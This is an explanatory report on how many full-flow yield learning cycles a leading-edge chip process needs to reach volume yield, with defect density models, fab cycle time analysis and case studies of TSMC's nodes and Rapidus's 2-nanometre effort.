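# How many learning cycles a leading-edge chip process needs to reach volume yield, and whether AI could reduce them

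## What is a yield learning cycle, and when is a chip process mature?

Yield learning is the work of turning a new chip manufacturing process, which at first produces mostly defective chips, into one that produces mostly working ones. Factories (fabs) build chips side by side on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, and the yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Yield learning starts again with each new generation of process, or node, which brings new materials and transistor shapes. Current nodes include N2 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other firms' designs, and 18A at Intel, its American rival. Hundreds of processing steps have to succeed on the same wafer. ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2003), a chapter of the roadmap that the chip industry used to publish, already counted 516.

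Engineers improve a node by repeatedly making wafers, testing them, working out why the bad chips failed and changing the process. One such round through the whole process is a full-flow cycle. It takes months, mainly because of the time a wafer spends in the fab, which is more than 100 days on TSMC's N3 node, according to 3DTested's *TSMC Begins Pilot Production of 3nm Chips*.

The number of these rounds a leading-edge node needs between its first working circuits and profitable volume matters because many of them are serial, with each depending on the result of the one before. Drawing on a survey of fabs at five chip companies, Leachman (2014) explains in *Yield Modeling and Analysis* that this happens because large losses hide smaller ones. Engineers at those fabs discovered some problems late, though they had been on the wafers since the start, because a worse problem had been killing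 the same chips. A company can pay for more wafers per round and more people to study them, but it is much harder to pay for the results of round five before round four is over. The number of serial rounds multiplied by the length of each therefore gives a rough lower limit on the time anyone needs to bring up a node, including a newcomer such as an AI developer that wants its own supply of advanced chips.

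### One full-flow cycle

Shang-Yi Chiang, who joined TSMC in the 1990s as its head of research and development, described the routine in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). His engineers simulated first, then ran a group of wafers with deliberate differences between them, measured and analysed what came out, and went round again. (He put the total at about six cycles per generation for the nodes of that era.)

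Simulation narrows the choice of settings before anyone processes a wafer. A good setting must tolerate small variations, since no machine repeats itself exactly. Chiang recalled a transistor designer who would pick any combination that met the requirements without checking nearby settings, so a small drift in the fab could sharply degrade the transistor. Engineers call the safe region around a setting the process window, and they use simulation largely to find a wide one.

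Engineers next run splits. Wafers travel through the fab in lots of up to 25, and in a split, engineers treat some wafers in a lot differently at a chosen step, say with a longer etch or a hotter anneal, and keep everything else the same. If the yields differ, the changed step is the likely reason. Wafers also differ by chance, so each setting needs several of them, and one lot can compare only a handful of settings.

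While the lot moves through the fab, inspection tools scan a sample of wafers at several points. The fabs in Leachman's survey tracked the order of the wafers between inspections, which let them distinguish defects added by the latest steps from earlier ones. At the end, probes test every chip electrically to produce a wafer map of passes and failures. Early in a node's life, the chips are often SRAM test chips, which are blocks of memory cells designed to expose defects. Each cell has an address, so engineers know where to look when one fails, whereas with a failing processor they may know only that something is broken.

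To find out why chips failed, engineers look at the pattern of dead chips on the wafer, where a ring suggests one kind of fault and a dead edge another. They also check whether the bad wafers all passed through the same machine, and they may eventually have to cut a chip open and examine it under an electron microscope. Semiconductor Engineering's *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning* describes this work as spread over test, design, process and failure-analysis teams that often pass data to each other by hand. Finding the cause can take as long as making the wafers did. ITRS set an industry target of tracing a new fault in about one cycle time, the number of days a wafer takes to get through the fab.

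Then the team decides what to change. Fabs favour causes for which they have physical evidence. One participant in Leachman's survey said, "We work on the problems that we can see." Particles are easier to see than a transistor that comes out slightly wrong, and Leachman thinks this is an important reason why some fabs underrated the yield lost to such transistors.

A short loop gets an answer sooner by running wafers through only part of the process. Engineers usually use it for the metal wiring, building the wiring layers on a wafer that has no transistors underneath and testing whether the lines connect. Thakurta (2024), in *Innovations in design of backend interconnect short loop test chips*, describes such chips as a way to develop the wiring and the transistors separately, so that work on one doesn't have to wait for the other. *Yield learning and process optimization on 65-nm CMOS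 technology* reports that short loops were also used for the isolation trenches between transistors, the gates and the contacts. Short loops cannot reveal problems caused by interactions between steps in different parts of the process, such as heat from a late step damaging an earlier layer, so engineers have to run wafers through the whole process to find them.

So counting cycles means counting full-flow rounds, each of which can include any number of short loops. There are far fewer cycles than lots because a fab starts new lots before earlier ones finish, and dozens may be at different stages on the same day. A lot adds a serial cycle only if its recipe depends on an earlier lot's results.

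### Yield and defect density

Engineers compare processes by their defect density, D0, which is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. Yield on its own is a poor comparison because it also depends on chip size. A larger chip has more area where defects can occur, so its yield is lower on the same process.

The simplest link between the two assumes that defects land independently and at random. A chip of area A then catches A × D0 defects on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it catches none:

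Y = exp(−A × D0)

For a chip of 1 square centimetre, a D0 of 1.0 gives a yield of 37 percent, a D0 of 0.5 gives 61 percent, and a D0 of 0.1 gives 90 percent.

Real defects cluster. A machine sheds a burst of particles, or a film peels near the wafer's edge, and several defects land on the same few chips. A chip can die only once, so the surplus does no further harm and more of the other chips survive. UMBC's *Economics*, a set of lecture notes, draws this on a wafer of 22 chips: 12 are good when the defects are spread out and 17 when they bunch. The negative binomial model allows for bunching by letting the defect density itself vary from place to place:

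Y = (1 + A × D0 / α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter α is small when defects bunch tightly. When α is 10 or more, the formula gives practically the same results as the Poisson formula. ITRS used a value of 2, changed it to 5, and later returned to 2. The table shows the results of both formulas for the 1 square centimetre chip and for one of 8 square centimetres, roughly the size of a large AI processor.

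| D0 per cm² | 1 cm², Poisson | 1 cm², negative binomial (α = 2) | 8 cm², Poisson | 8 cm², negative binomial (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 44% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 45% | 51% |

For the small chip, the choice of formula makes little difference once D0 is low, which fits Leachman's rule that Poisson is accurate while A × D0 stays below 1. For the large chip, it matters a lot, both when predicting yield from D0 and when inferring D0 from yield. An engineer who saw an 11 percent yield on the 8 square centimetre chip would infer a D0 of 0.5 from the negative binomial formula but 0.27 from Poisson. The engineer could not tell from the yield alone which is right, because α has to come from data on where the defects fell.

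The table also shows who needs a very clean process. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the small chip's yield by less than half. It raises the large chip's more than fourfold under the negative binomial formula. (Designers of big processors soften this by including spare blocks that can stand in for dead ones.)

### Which failures D0 counts

Yield losses fall into three broad types. Random losses come from stray particles and similar accidents that can occur anywhere on the wafer. Systematic losses recur because a pattern or process setting is wrong. For example, chips around the rim of each wafer may fail because a film is too thin there. Parametric losses are chips that function but miss their speed or power targets.

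Strictly speaking, D0 describes only random losses. Overall yield is usually calculated as the product of a random-limited yield and a systematic-limited yield, and ITRS counted parametric losses as systematic. Its reference processor, a 1.4-square-centimetre chip in volume production, had a random-limited yield of 83 percent and a systematic-limited yield of 90 percent, for 75 percent overall. For this chip, the roadmap listed both a random D0 of 0.14 per square centimetre and an "overall" D0 of 0.22, which is the result of the negative binomial formula if every failed chip is attributed to defects.

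The gap is wider when a process is young. One 180-nanometre product in Leachman's survey yielded 36 percent, from a systematic-limited yield of 55 percent and a random-limited yield of 66 percent. Its random D0 was 1.44, but if defects were blamed for all the losses, the Poisson formula would give about 3.5. Even a careful separation misclassifies some losses, because the standard method sorts them by whether they grow with chip area. Losses at the wafer's edge grow with chip area, so some of them are counted in D0 although no defect caused them.

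When a company quotes a single D0, it is therefore not entirely clear which losses the figure includes. Parametric losses are the most likely to be missing, because a wafer with almost no defects can still produce chips that run too slowly. The losses outside a strict D0 are not small. Systematic loss exceeded random loss in eight of the eleven products that Leachman broke down this way, though he counted abnormal bursts of particles as systematic, which tends to raise that number. These products were made at nodes from 350 down to 130 nanometres, which are long obsolete at the leading edge.

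### Where the count starts and where it stops

This report counts learning cycles from first silicon, the first wafers of a new node with working test circuits, usually SRAM. In April 2015 TSMC's co-chief executive Mark Liu said that a 256-megabit SRAM test chip on the coming 10-nanometre node was yielding fully functional parts, and that he expected the volume ramp in the fourth quarter of 2016, about a year and a half later. Electronics360's *TSMC Aims for 7nm in 2017* (2015) reported his remarks and described the stage in between, risk production, in which customers run complete circuits while the process may still change and bear the cost if the chips fail. Risk production can last about six months.

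Intel uses the same term, risk production, for a later stage of development. Its 18A node entered risk production in the spring of 2025, and Intel's *Vision Highlights* called this the final stage before volume production. Kevin O'Buckley, who ran Intel's foundry services, said in remarks quoted in OC3D's *Intel lists Panther Lake as a 2026 product* that Intel was freezing the technology at that point and still had to scale up from hundreds of units a day to hundreds of thousands. Any comparison of the two companies by this milestone has to account for whether the recipe is frozen, because most of the process development is then over, whereas several learning cycles may remain if customers and the foundry are still changing it.

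Volume production is manufacture for sale at scale, and when to start it is as much a business decision as a technical one. A company with scarce capacity and eager customers can start at a yield that would ruin a company selling cheap chips. Intel's 18A process is a recent example. In October 2025, chief financial officer David Zinsner said that yields were "adequate to address the supply" but too low for the profit margins Intel needed, and that he expected them to be high enough by about the end of 2026 (The Next Platform, *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs*, 2025). In July 2026, Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, reported that 18A was in volume production across several products, that yields were still improving, and that the cost of the main version of Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor had fallen by roughly half since January.

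A node must also pass reliability qualification, a separate test of whether chips keep working over time. Even this test can miss problems, and Chiang recalled an insulating film that passed it in development but then failed in volume production.

"Mature" can mean that volume production has begun, or that D0 has fallen to about 0.1, where a 1 square centimetre chip yields 90 percent. TSMC's N7 node entered volume production in April 2018, according to TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020). *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) gives N7 a D0 of 0.09 nine months after volume production began. At around three months a cycle, that is enough time for about three more cycles. ITRS defined the ramp as the climb from 30 to 80 percent yield. On its reference processor, this corresponds to a fall in overall D0 from about 1.2 to 0.17, which is closer to the stricter meaning of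 "mature".

The number of learning cycles needed to reach maturity can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. Suppose a fab starts at a D0 of 2.0 and each cycle removes 30 percent of the remaining defects. It would take four cycles to get below 0.5, a level that Cutress describes as usually good, and nine to get below 0.1. Real fabs do not improve this steadily, but Leachman's survey also found that stricter thresholds took longer to reach. At the 250-nanometre node, the quickest participants needed 22 months from the first product-like wafer to cut yield loss to 50 percent on a chip of half a square centimetre, and 61 months to cut it to 20 percent. At 180 nanometres, the figures were 24 and 36 months.

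Which meaning to use depends on what the chips are for. An AI developer willing to pay for a lot of scrap to get its own processors could stop counting learning cycles when volume production begins. But its chips would be large, and at a D0 of 0.5 it would scrap about nine in ten of them.

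## How long does one full cycle take, and how short could it be?

Chipmakers don't disclose how many days a wafer spends in the fab, so outsiders estimate this cycle time by multiplying the number of mask layers, or patterning passes, by the days per layer. The estimate is usable because each layer requires a similar round of work. Machines deposit a film, coat it with light-sensitive resist, and shine light through a mask, which is a stencil of the pattern. They then etch the film, strip the resist, and clean and measure the wafer.

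*Embracing Chaos* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reports that TSMC's N5 node has about 81 masks. At 1.5 days per mask, processing them all takes about 120 days.

The days per layer are the less certain of the two numbers. Leachman told Semiconductor Engineering in 2017 that fabs averaged 1 to 1.5 days and that the best managed 0.8. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated collected other figures, including 1.5 days from the chief technology officer of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in 2017 and 1.5 to 2 days from a Qualcomm engineer in 2019. At 0.8 to 2 days per layer, N5 could take 65 to 162 days.

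Other evidence puts current nodes around the middle of that range. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days) for advanced processes in 2021 (quoted in EmbeddedRelated), and TSMC's N3 takes more than 100 days. For 2-nanometre chips, Atsuyoshi Koike, who runs the Japanese start-up Rapidus, gave 120 days as the standard time in a conventional fab (Koike (2025), in *Up and Running with Rapidus*). He is selling a faster alternative, so he has some reason to make conventional fabs look slow. His colleague Kazunari Ishimaru gave a longer time in a talk abstract, writing that a wafer takes "nearly six months".

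A fab that has settled into volume production may be much faster. Under Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average time a wafer spends in the fab equals the number of wafers in progress divided by the rate at which new ones arrive. Patel and Ahmad describe a very large fab with about 250,000 wafers in progress and 100,000 new ones each month. That works out to 2.5 months, or 76 days, which is less than a day per layer for a process with 81 masks. These are round numbers for a generic fab, but they fit Semiconductor Engineering's report that cycle time is long when a process is new and falls as it matures. Most yield learning happens while the process is new and cycles are still slow.

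Newer nodes don't necessarily have many more layers. The count rose from 40 or 50 at 28 nanometres to about 60 at 14, and in 2017 the industry expected 100 at 5 nanometres if it kept using the lithography machines of the time. Those machines needed several masks to print one dense layer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can often do it with one, and a manager at ASML, which makes them, told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could cut the cycle time at 7 nanometres by at least a month. Chipmakers have used EUV more with each node since. N3 uses 6.5 times as many EUV masks as N7, according to Ishimaru (2024) in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The increased use of EUV may be why the cycle times reported for 3- and 2-nanometre processes don't exceed the estimate for N5.

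### Why wafers wait

Wafers spend most of their cycle time waiting for machines. EmbeddedRelated contrasts a fab with a bottling plant, where every bottle moves along one line at the same pace and nothing queues. In a fab, each lot of wafers returns to the same groups of machines dozens of times, so a lot on its tenth layer competes with lots on their fiftieth. Machines also break down, and some need a new setup between recipes. Some furnaces process several lots together, so the first lot to arrive may have to wait for the others. As a result, work reaches each machine in bunches.

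A machine with plenty of spare time clears a bunch quickly. A machine that is nearly always busy takes far longer, because new lots keep arriving while it works through the old ones. Kingman's formula, a standard approximation for a single machine, puts this in numbers:

Total time ÷ processing time = 1 + V × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the utilisation, the share of time the machine is busy. V measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. It is 0 for the perfect bottling plant and 1 when both are completely random.

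| Utilisation | Total ÷ processing time, V = 1 | Total ÷ processing time, V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 10.5 |

Raising utilisation from 50 to 70 percent adds relatively little to cycle time, whereas going from 90 to 95 percent roughly doubles cycle time. Making the work more regular shortens it at every level of utilisation, and regularity depends partly on how machines fail. *10 More Recommendations for Improving*, from the fab software vendor INFICON, recommends shortening breakdowns before trying to make them rarer, because the work that piles up during a long breakdown keeps causing delays well after the repair.

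Fabs accept the queues because their machines are expensive and lose value as fast when idle as when busy, so a company that sells wafers wants them nearly full. The ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab at very low utilisation can run at "raw processing times". Much of the 120 days therefore results from an economic choice. An owner who cared more about speed than cost per wafer could buy extra machines and leave them idle part of the time.

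### The processing-time floor

Without queueing, processing 81 layers would take 17 to 54 days by one estimate. It relies on a post by jms_embedded in *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, a thread on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. From published figures, this user gathered that total cycle time is usually 3 to 5 times the processing time. If each layer takes 1 to 2 days in total, 5 to 16 hours of that is processing.

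The range is wide partly because it combines the fastest fabs with the slowest. If a layer takes 1.5 days, as in the 120-day estimate, the same ratios give 24 to 40 days.

This evidence is thin, since it is a forum user's summary of other people's numbers. Others in the thread put the processing time far lower. One suggested that it might total only 24 hours for a logic chip. Another estimate was that wafers spend less than 5 percent of their time being processed, which would be under 6 days out of 120.

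Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of processing time. Leachman gave the example of a lithography scanner that needs one minute per wafer, but 45 minutes pass before a robot can take the lot away, because no wafer leaves until all 25 have gone through. Those 45 minutes count as processing for the lot, even though each wafer spends nearly all of them waiting. A floor of 17 to 54 days is therefore reasonable for full lots in a conventional fab. A lot of five wafers could take much less time, but it would have too few wafers to compare many settings.

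### Hot lots

A fab can already get some wafers through much faster by making them a hot lot, which goes to the front of the queue at every machine. Koike put the time in a conventional fab at 50 days for a "super hot" lot and 120 days for a standard one. Across 81 layers, 50 days is about 15 hours per layer. That is within the forum estimate of processing time, so a super hot lot may spend almost no time queuing.

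Only a few lots can have this priority, because it works by making other lots wait. Even a few are disruptive. A contributor to the thread that jms_embedded started called hot lots the fab manager's nightmare, because staff may hold machines idle for hours waiting for one to arrive. By this account, one lot saves 30 days while tens of others lose a few days each. If 20 lots lose three days each, the fab loses 60 lot-days to save 30.

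Hot lots delay ordinary lots most when the fab is full. If holding machines for hot lots leaves less capacity for other work, and utilisation rises from 90 to 92 percent as a result, ordinary lots take about 23 percent longer by Kingman's formula with V at 0.5. INFICON advises fabs to set the minimum number of hot lots at zero, so that nobody fills priority slots just because they exist.

Yield learning is a good use for the slots, since engineers need answers from a few lots quickly and don't need many finished wafers. A newcomer may not even need the slots. With no customers yet, its fab is mostly empty, and every lot in it is close to being a hot lot. (Its machines are also new and its staff are still learning to run them, which pushes the other way.)

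### Rapidus's attempt at a faster fab

Rapidus has built its business around short cycle times. It was founded in August 2022 and uses a 2-nanometre process from IBM, which trained more than 150 Rapidus engineers in New York State. The Japanese government plans to put in about ¥2.9 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Rapidus is the only recent company that has tried to enter leading-edge chipmaking from scratch, so it is the closest example of what an AI developer would face if it built its own fab.

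Rapidus's central idea is to process wafers one at a time at every step. TSMC, Intel and Samsung already do this for patterning and etching, but they use batches for steps such as oxidation, cleaning and annealing (Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*). Batches save machine time but slow down the wafers. A lot may wait for a furnace to fill, spend hours inside, and then reach the next machine at the same time as the other lots from that furnace. Single-wafer machines avoid the wait and release wafers more steadily, which should shorten queues at later steps. Rapidus is also replacing the usual overhead rail transport with a grid modeled on automated warehouses (Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025)).

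With all this, Koike expects a standard lot to take 50 days and a super hot lot 15. He labelled the figures in-house research data, and they were not measured in a production fab. The idea goes back to a paper he wrote in 2000, when he was running Trecenti, a joint venture between Japan's Hitachi and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. Ishimaru reproduced the paper's simulation of 25-wafer and 13-wafer lots, in which single-wafer processing cut cycle time by up to 60 percent. The 50-day target for standard lots would be a 58 percent cut from 120 days, close to the simulation's best result.

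The 15-day target is more ambitious. On a process with 81 layers, it would allow about 4.4 hours per layer, which is below the low end of the forum estimate for conventional fabs. Rapidus could reach it only by shortening the processing itself, which might be possible with smaller lots and no batch processing.

Rapidus also expects to learn more from each wafer. A batch furnace heats all its wafers to the same temperature, so comparing four temperatures takes four runs, whereas a single-wafer machine can use a different temperature for each wafer in a lot. Engineers can also measure one wafer and correct the settings before the next goes in. Ishimaru promised 100 times the usual volume of silicon data, which the company plans to feed to AI models that look for the causes of defects and adjust the process. According to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, the aim is to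 bring a new chip to commercial yield within three to six months of finalizing its design, compared with about a year for the industry at advanced nodes. Six months allows at most three full 50-day cycles, even if testing takes no time, so the plan relies on learning a lot from each cycle as well as running it quickly.

Tom's Hardware warns that single-wafer equipment is more complex and costly than batch equipment, and that its lower throughput could even lengthen cycle times. One reader of that article calculated that a bath that cleans 24 wafers together in 15 minutes would need six hours to clean them one by one. Single-wafer cleaners use quicker recipes, so the real gap is smaller. To match the output of a conventional fab without creating new queues, Rapidus would have to buy more machines for these steps. *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov,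 2026) reports that the company nevertheless plans to charge about $20,000 per wafer, which is less than TSMC charges.

Rapidus's 50-day target is hard to reconcile with its plan to grow from about 6,000 wafer starts a month to 25,000 within its first year of production. Tom's Hardware notes that the fab is only economical if it fills that capacity, but wafers move more slowly through a full fab. A 50-day cycle on a nearly empty pilot line would therefore be little evidence that Rapidus could sustain that pace at 25,000 wafers a month.

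### What Rapidus has achieved so far

Rapidus's first test lot moved very fast. Koike showed that it entered the fab on 16 June 2025, spent 12 days and 18 hours in wafer processing, and then underwent testing until 10 July. The resulting curves showed that the new transistors switched on and carried current as they should. A planning document from Japan's economy ministry, METI, also records that Rapidus made 2-nanometre transistors that July and confirmed that they worked.

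Koike did not give the number of layers, but the 12-day run was probably only a partial flow. Testing a single transistor requires the transistor, its contacts and a little wiring to connect the probes, so most of the wiring layers of a finished chip can be left out. The speed also suggests a partial flow. A process with 81 layers would have had to average 3.8 hours per layer, faster than Rapidus's target for super hot lots, on a line that had made its first EUV exposure only in April. If the flow was partial, the 12 days are closer to a short loop than to a full cycle, and they are not evidence that a 15-day cycle is possible.

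The transistor curves also don't show yield. Koike did not disclose how many working chips the wafers held (Bloomberg, *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype*, 2025), and a year later Tom's Hardware noted that Rapidus still had not published a yield figure.

In November 2026, people familiar with the matter said that Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM, which it had needed to produce reliably by the summer to stay on schedule, and that it was at least months behind (Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026)). *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) attributes the difficulty to integration, with the transistors working on their own but not yet together as memory cells. A chip needs hundreds of millions of these cells, so a fault too rare to show up in a few test transistors can still ruin the memory.

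Rapidus called its development work confidential and said it was still aiming for mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, which begins in October 2027 (EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026)). In early December, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that only standard chips would meet that date and that the versions for AI data centres had slipped to fiscal 2028 or later. Nikkei attributed the delay to a more complex design kit, the set of rules and models that customers use to design chips for the process, and did not mention SRAM.

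The count of learning cycles also starts at working SRAM, so if the reports are right, Rapidus has not started counting. Sixteen months passed between its first transistors and the reports about SRAM, enough time for nine cycles of 50 days or four of 120. Without the actual cycle times, outsiders cannot tell whether Rapidus ran many quick cycles and learned too little from them, or whether its full-flow cycles have been slow after all.

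### Time outside the fab line

Testing and diagnosis add to the cycle, and new masks sometimes do too. When engineers change a pattern, a mask shop has to make a new mask, which took about 7 days at 28 nanometres and nearly 13 at 20 and 16 nanometres, according to an industry survey that Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017. Masks often cause no delay, because a change of temperature or etch time doesn't need a new one, and the shop can make masks for late layers while the wafers are still going through early ones. Testing is harder to avoid, and took 12 days in Rapidus's run, about as long as the processing. Engineers then have to find the cause of any failure, and the old ITRS target allowed roughly as much time for this as the wafer spends in the fab. If a wafer spends 120 days in the fab, the learning cycle can therefore take from a little over four months to about eight. If the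 fab time fell to 15 days, testing and diagnosis could easily become the longest part of the cycle, and engineers' working hours would matter more (TSMC has run development in three shifts).

### Many lots, few serial cycles

Suppose a development line starts one lot a day and each lot takes 120 days. By Little's law, the line has 120 lots in progress at any time. It finishes 365 lots a year, so new results arrive every day.

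But each result is about a recipe that is 120 days old. If today's result reveals a mistake in one of the first steps, the earliest lot that can avoid it starts tomorrow, and engineers will not see the outcome for another 120 days. So they can make at most three such corrections in a row each year, and fewer once testing and diagnosis are included. Starting two lots a day would not raise that limit, and might lower it because the extra lots would lengthen the queues at the machines.

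Mistakes in late steps are quicker to correct. If the fault is in a step that wafers reach on day 90, engineers can apply the fix to lots about to reach it and see the result about 30 days later. They can also keep part-finished wafers in stock for this purpose. EmbeddedRelated describes a similar practice in commercial fabs, which store part-finished wafers and complete them as different products when orders come in. The cycle takes the full 120 days when a fault is in the early steps, where the transistors are made, and shows up only once the chip is complete. If inspection catches the fault along the way, the cycle is shorter.

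Lots started between a mistake and its discovery are often wasted. With 120 lots of 25 wafers in progress, a serious mistake in the first step affects 3,000 wafers before anyone sees it in the final test. At Rapidus's planned price of $20,000 per wafer, those would be worth $60 million. On a 50-day line with the same number of starts, the mistake would affect 1,250 wafers, and engineers could make up to seven successive corrections a year. INFICON's *Why and How Fabs Should Focus on CT Improvement* similarly notes that when a product in volume production changes, a fab with fewer wafers in progress has fewer to rework or scrap.

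## What do TSMC's published defect figures show?

TSMC publishes two kinds of figures that help show how quickly its nodes improve. It reports defect densities for nodes in or near volume production, sometimes as numbers and sometimes only as curves on a chart. For nodes still years from production, it reports the yield of a 256-megabit SRAM test chip. The two are hard to connect because TSMC doesn't seem to have published both as numbers for any recent node.

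### Defect density in volume production

Cutress gives a defect density (D0) of 0.09 per square centimetre for N7 three quarters into volume production, and 0.10 to 0.11 for N5 in August 2020, when N5 was already in volume production. He appears to have read the N5 value off a chart at TSMC's technology symposium. TSMC expected N5's D0 to fall below 0.10 in the next quarter.

N5 probably improved faster. According to an earlier headline on AnandTech, where Cutress wrote, N5 was on track for volume production in the second quarter of 2020, so the August figure probably dates from at most five months into production. TSMC's chart also showed a lower D0 for N5 than for N7 at the same point in development. Cutress suggests that EUV lithography helped by removing process steps, each of which can add defects.

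The difference between 0.09 and 0.11 matters mainly for large chips. Under the Poisson formula, a chip of 8 square centimetres yields 49 percent at the lower figure and 41 percent at the higher. The timing of these figures matters more for counting learning cycles. Five months is enough for about one full cycle, so N5's D0 was probably not far above 0.1 when volume production began. Even if it started at 0.2, that one cycle would have had to halve it. TSMC therefore seems to do most of its yield learning before volume production. Its D0 reaches about 0.1 only months after volume production begins, so a TSMC process becomes "mature" in both senses at nearly the same time. That may not be true for a company that starts selling at a lower yield.

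TSMC doesn't seem to have published an absolute D0 for N3, which went into volume production after N5. One hint that N3 was harder is a headline on ComputerBase's *TSMC* news page reporting yield problems with N3P, a later version of the node.

### The April 2025 chart

At its North American symposium in April 2025, TSMC showed a chart comparing the defect density (D0) of its N7, N5, N3 and N2 nodes. TSMC aligned the curves at the start of volume production, and the horizontal axis runs from three quarters before that point to six quarters after it. N2's curve ends two quarters before that point because N2 was not yet in volume production.

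The vertical axis has no numbers. A reader can see whether one curve lies above another, but not whether N2 stood at 0.15 or 0.5, or how large a difference in defect density a gap between curves represents.

The horizontal axis also omits how long each node took to develop. It counts quarters from a date TSMC chose, the start of volume production, and TSMC presumably starts volume production when a node's yield is good enough. If it applies a similar standard each time, the curves will come close together around that date, and a node that needed five years of development could look nearly the same as one that needed three. The chart is therefore evidence of how steeply defects fall near the start of production, but it shows very little about the total amount of learning.

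Published accounts of the chart also conflict on where N2 stood. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that N2 had a lower D0 than N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage, but later describes N2's curve as starting above N5's and closely matching N3's. The article's image can't settle this, because it is credited "Data by TSMC, re-drawn by DALL-E/Chat-GPT", and an image generator can easily shift a curve enough to change which of several nearby curves is lower.

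ComputerBase, which published TSMC's slide, describes N2's defect rate in its headline as "wie" (like) that of N3, N5 and N7, rather than lower. The Taiwanese newspaper Ctee, as relayed by the hardware site TechPowerUp, reported that N2's defect rate was comparable to that of the 5-nanometre family and lower than those of N7 and N3 at the same stage.

These accounts are consistent if N2 was roughly level with N5 and slightly better than N3 and N7. The claim that N2 beat N5 has the least support, since only Tom's Hardware makes it and its own description of the curves contradicts it. Being level with N5 was still a good result, because N2 is TSMC's first node with a new kind of transistor, while the other three used an older design that the company knew well.

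In *TSMC Discloses N2 Defect Density Lower Than N3 At The Same Stage* on the SemiWiki forum, fansink inferred that N2's D0 was below 0.2 in April 2025, which TSMC has not confirmed. Three months earlier, T0@st's *TSMC Reportedly Ahead of Schedule with 2 nm Trial Production* had passed on insider reports of a 60 percent yield in trial production. Neither the reports nor TSMC gave the chip's size. Under the Poisson formula, a 60 percent yield implies a D0 of about 0.5 for a chip of 1 square centimetre. At a D0 of 0.2, the same yield would require a chip of about 2.5 square centimetres, which is large for a trial product. Unless the chip was that large, either D0 fell very quickly in early 2025 or at least one of the numbers is wrong.

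### N2 since the chart

N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, as the chart implied. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed this on the October 2026 earnings call and described the yield as good but gave no D0, according to the transcript in 张, *台积电法说会*.

Rißka reported in *TSMC-Quartalszahlen* that N2 brought in its first revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when it made up 3 percent of the total. In the third quarter it reached 8 percent of wafer revenue. The delay of about two quarters between the start of volume production and first revenue would be expected if "volume production" starts when wafers enter the fab, since wafers take about four months to process and the chips then need testing and packaging. If so, a D0 measured one quarter after volume production begins may come from some of the first wafers of the ramp.

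TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4 percent in the third quarter, which *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes to rising shipments of 2-nanometre chips. This is weak evidence about yield, because a new node lowers margins even when it yields well. TSMC has to spread the cost of new machines over relatively few wafers at first.

The evidence that N2 kept its lead over N3 is slightly better. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a summary drafted with AI assistance, repeats a claim from TSMC's 2026 symposium that N2's yield has improved faster than N3's did, even though TSMC is starting N2 in five fab phases in its first year. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, reports that customers had also sent TSMC four times as many finished designs for N2 as they had for N3 at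 the same stage. TSMC holds that higher volume and a wider variety of products speed up learning.

### SRAM yields, two years earlier

For the period before the April 2025 chart begins, the best public evidence is the yield of the 256-megabit SRAM test chip. TSMC has reported this yield twice for N2 and twice for A14, the next full-generation node after N2. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* collects all four figures. The table's last column gives the time to the fourth quarter of 2025 for N2 and to the second half of 2028 for A14, when Tom's Hardware expects mass production to begin.

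| Node | Date of announcement | SRAM yield | Transistor performance, share of target | Months before volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | April 2023 | above 50% | above 80% | 30–32 |
| N2 | April 2024 | above 80% | above 90% | 18–20 |
| A14 | April 2026 | above 80% | above 85% | 27–32 (planned) |
| A14 | July 2026 | close to 90% | close to 90% | 24–29 (planned) |

A yield on its own doesn't show how many defects remain, but two yields of the same chip show how far defects have fallen. Rearranging the Poisson formula gives the average number of defects per chip:

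A × D0 = −ln Y

Dividing the earlier value by the later one cancels the area A, because the chip has not changed size:

D0 (earlier) ÷ D0 (later) = ln Y (earlier) ÷ ln Y (later)

N2's D0 fell about threefold between April 2023 and April 2024, since ln 0.5 is −0.69 and ln 0.8 is −0.22. A14's D0 fell about twofold between April and July 2026, since ln 0.8 is −0.22 and ln 0.9 is −0.11.

The logarithms matter because the same gain in yield requires a larger proportional cut in defects as yield rises. Going from 80 to 90 percent requires removing about half of the remaining defects, though it is only a third of the percentage-point gain from 50 to 80. Going from 90 to 95 percent requires halving them again.

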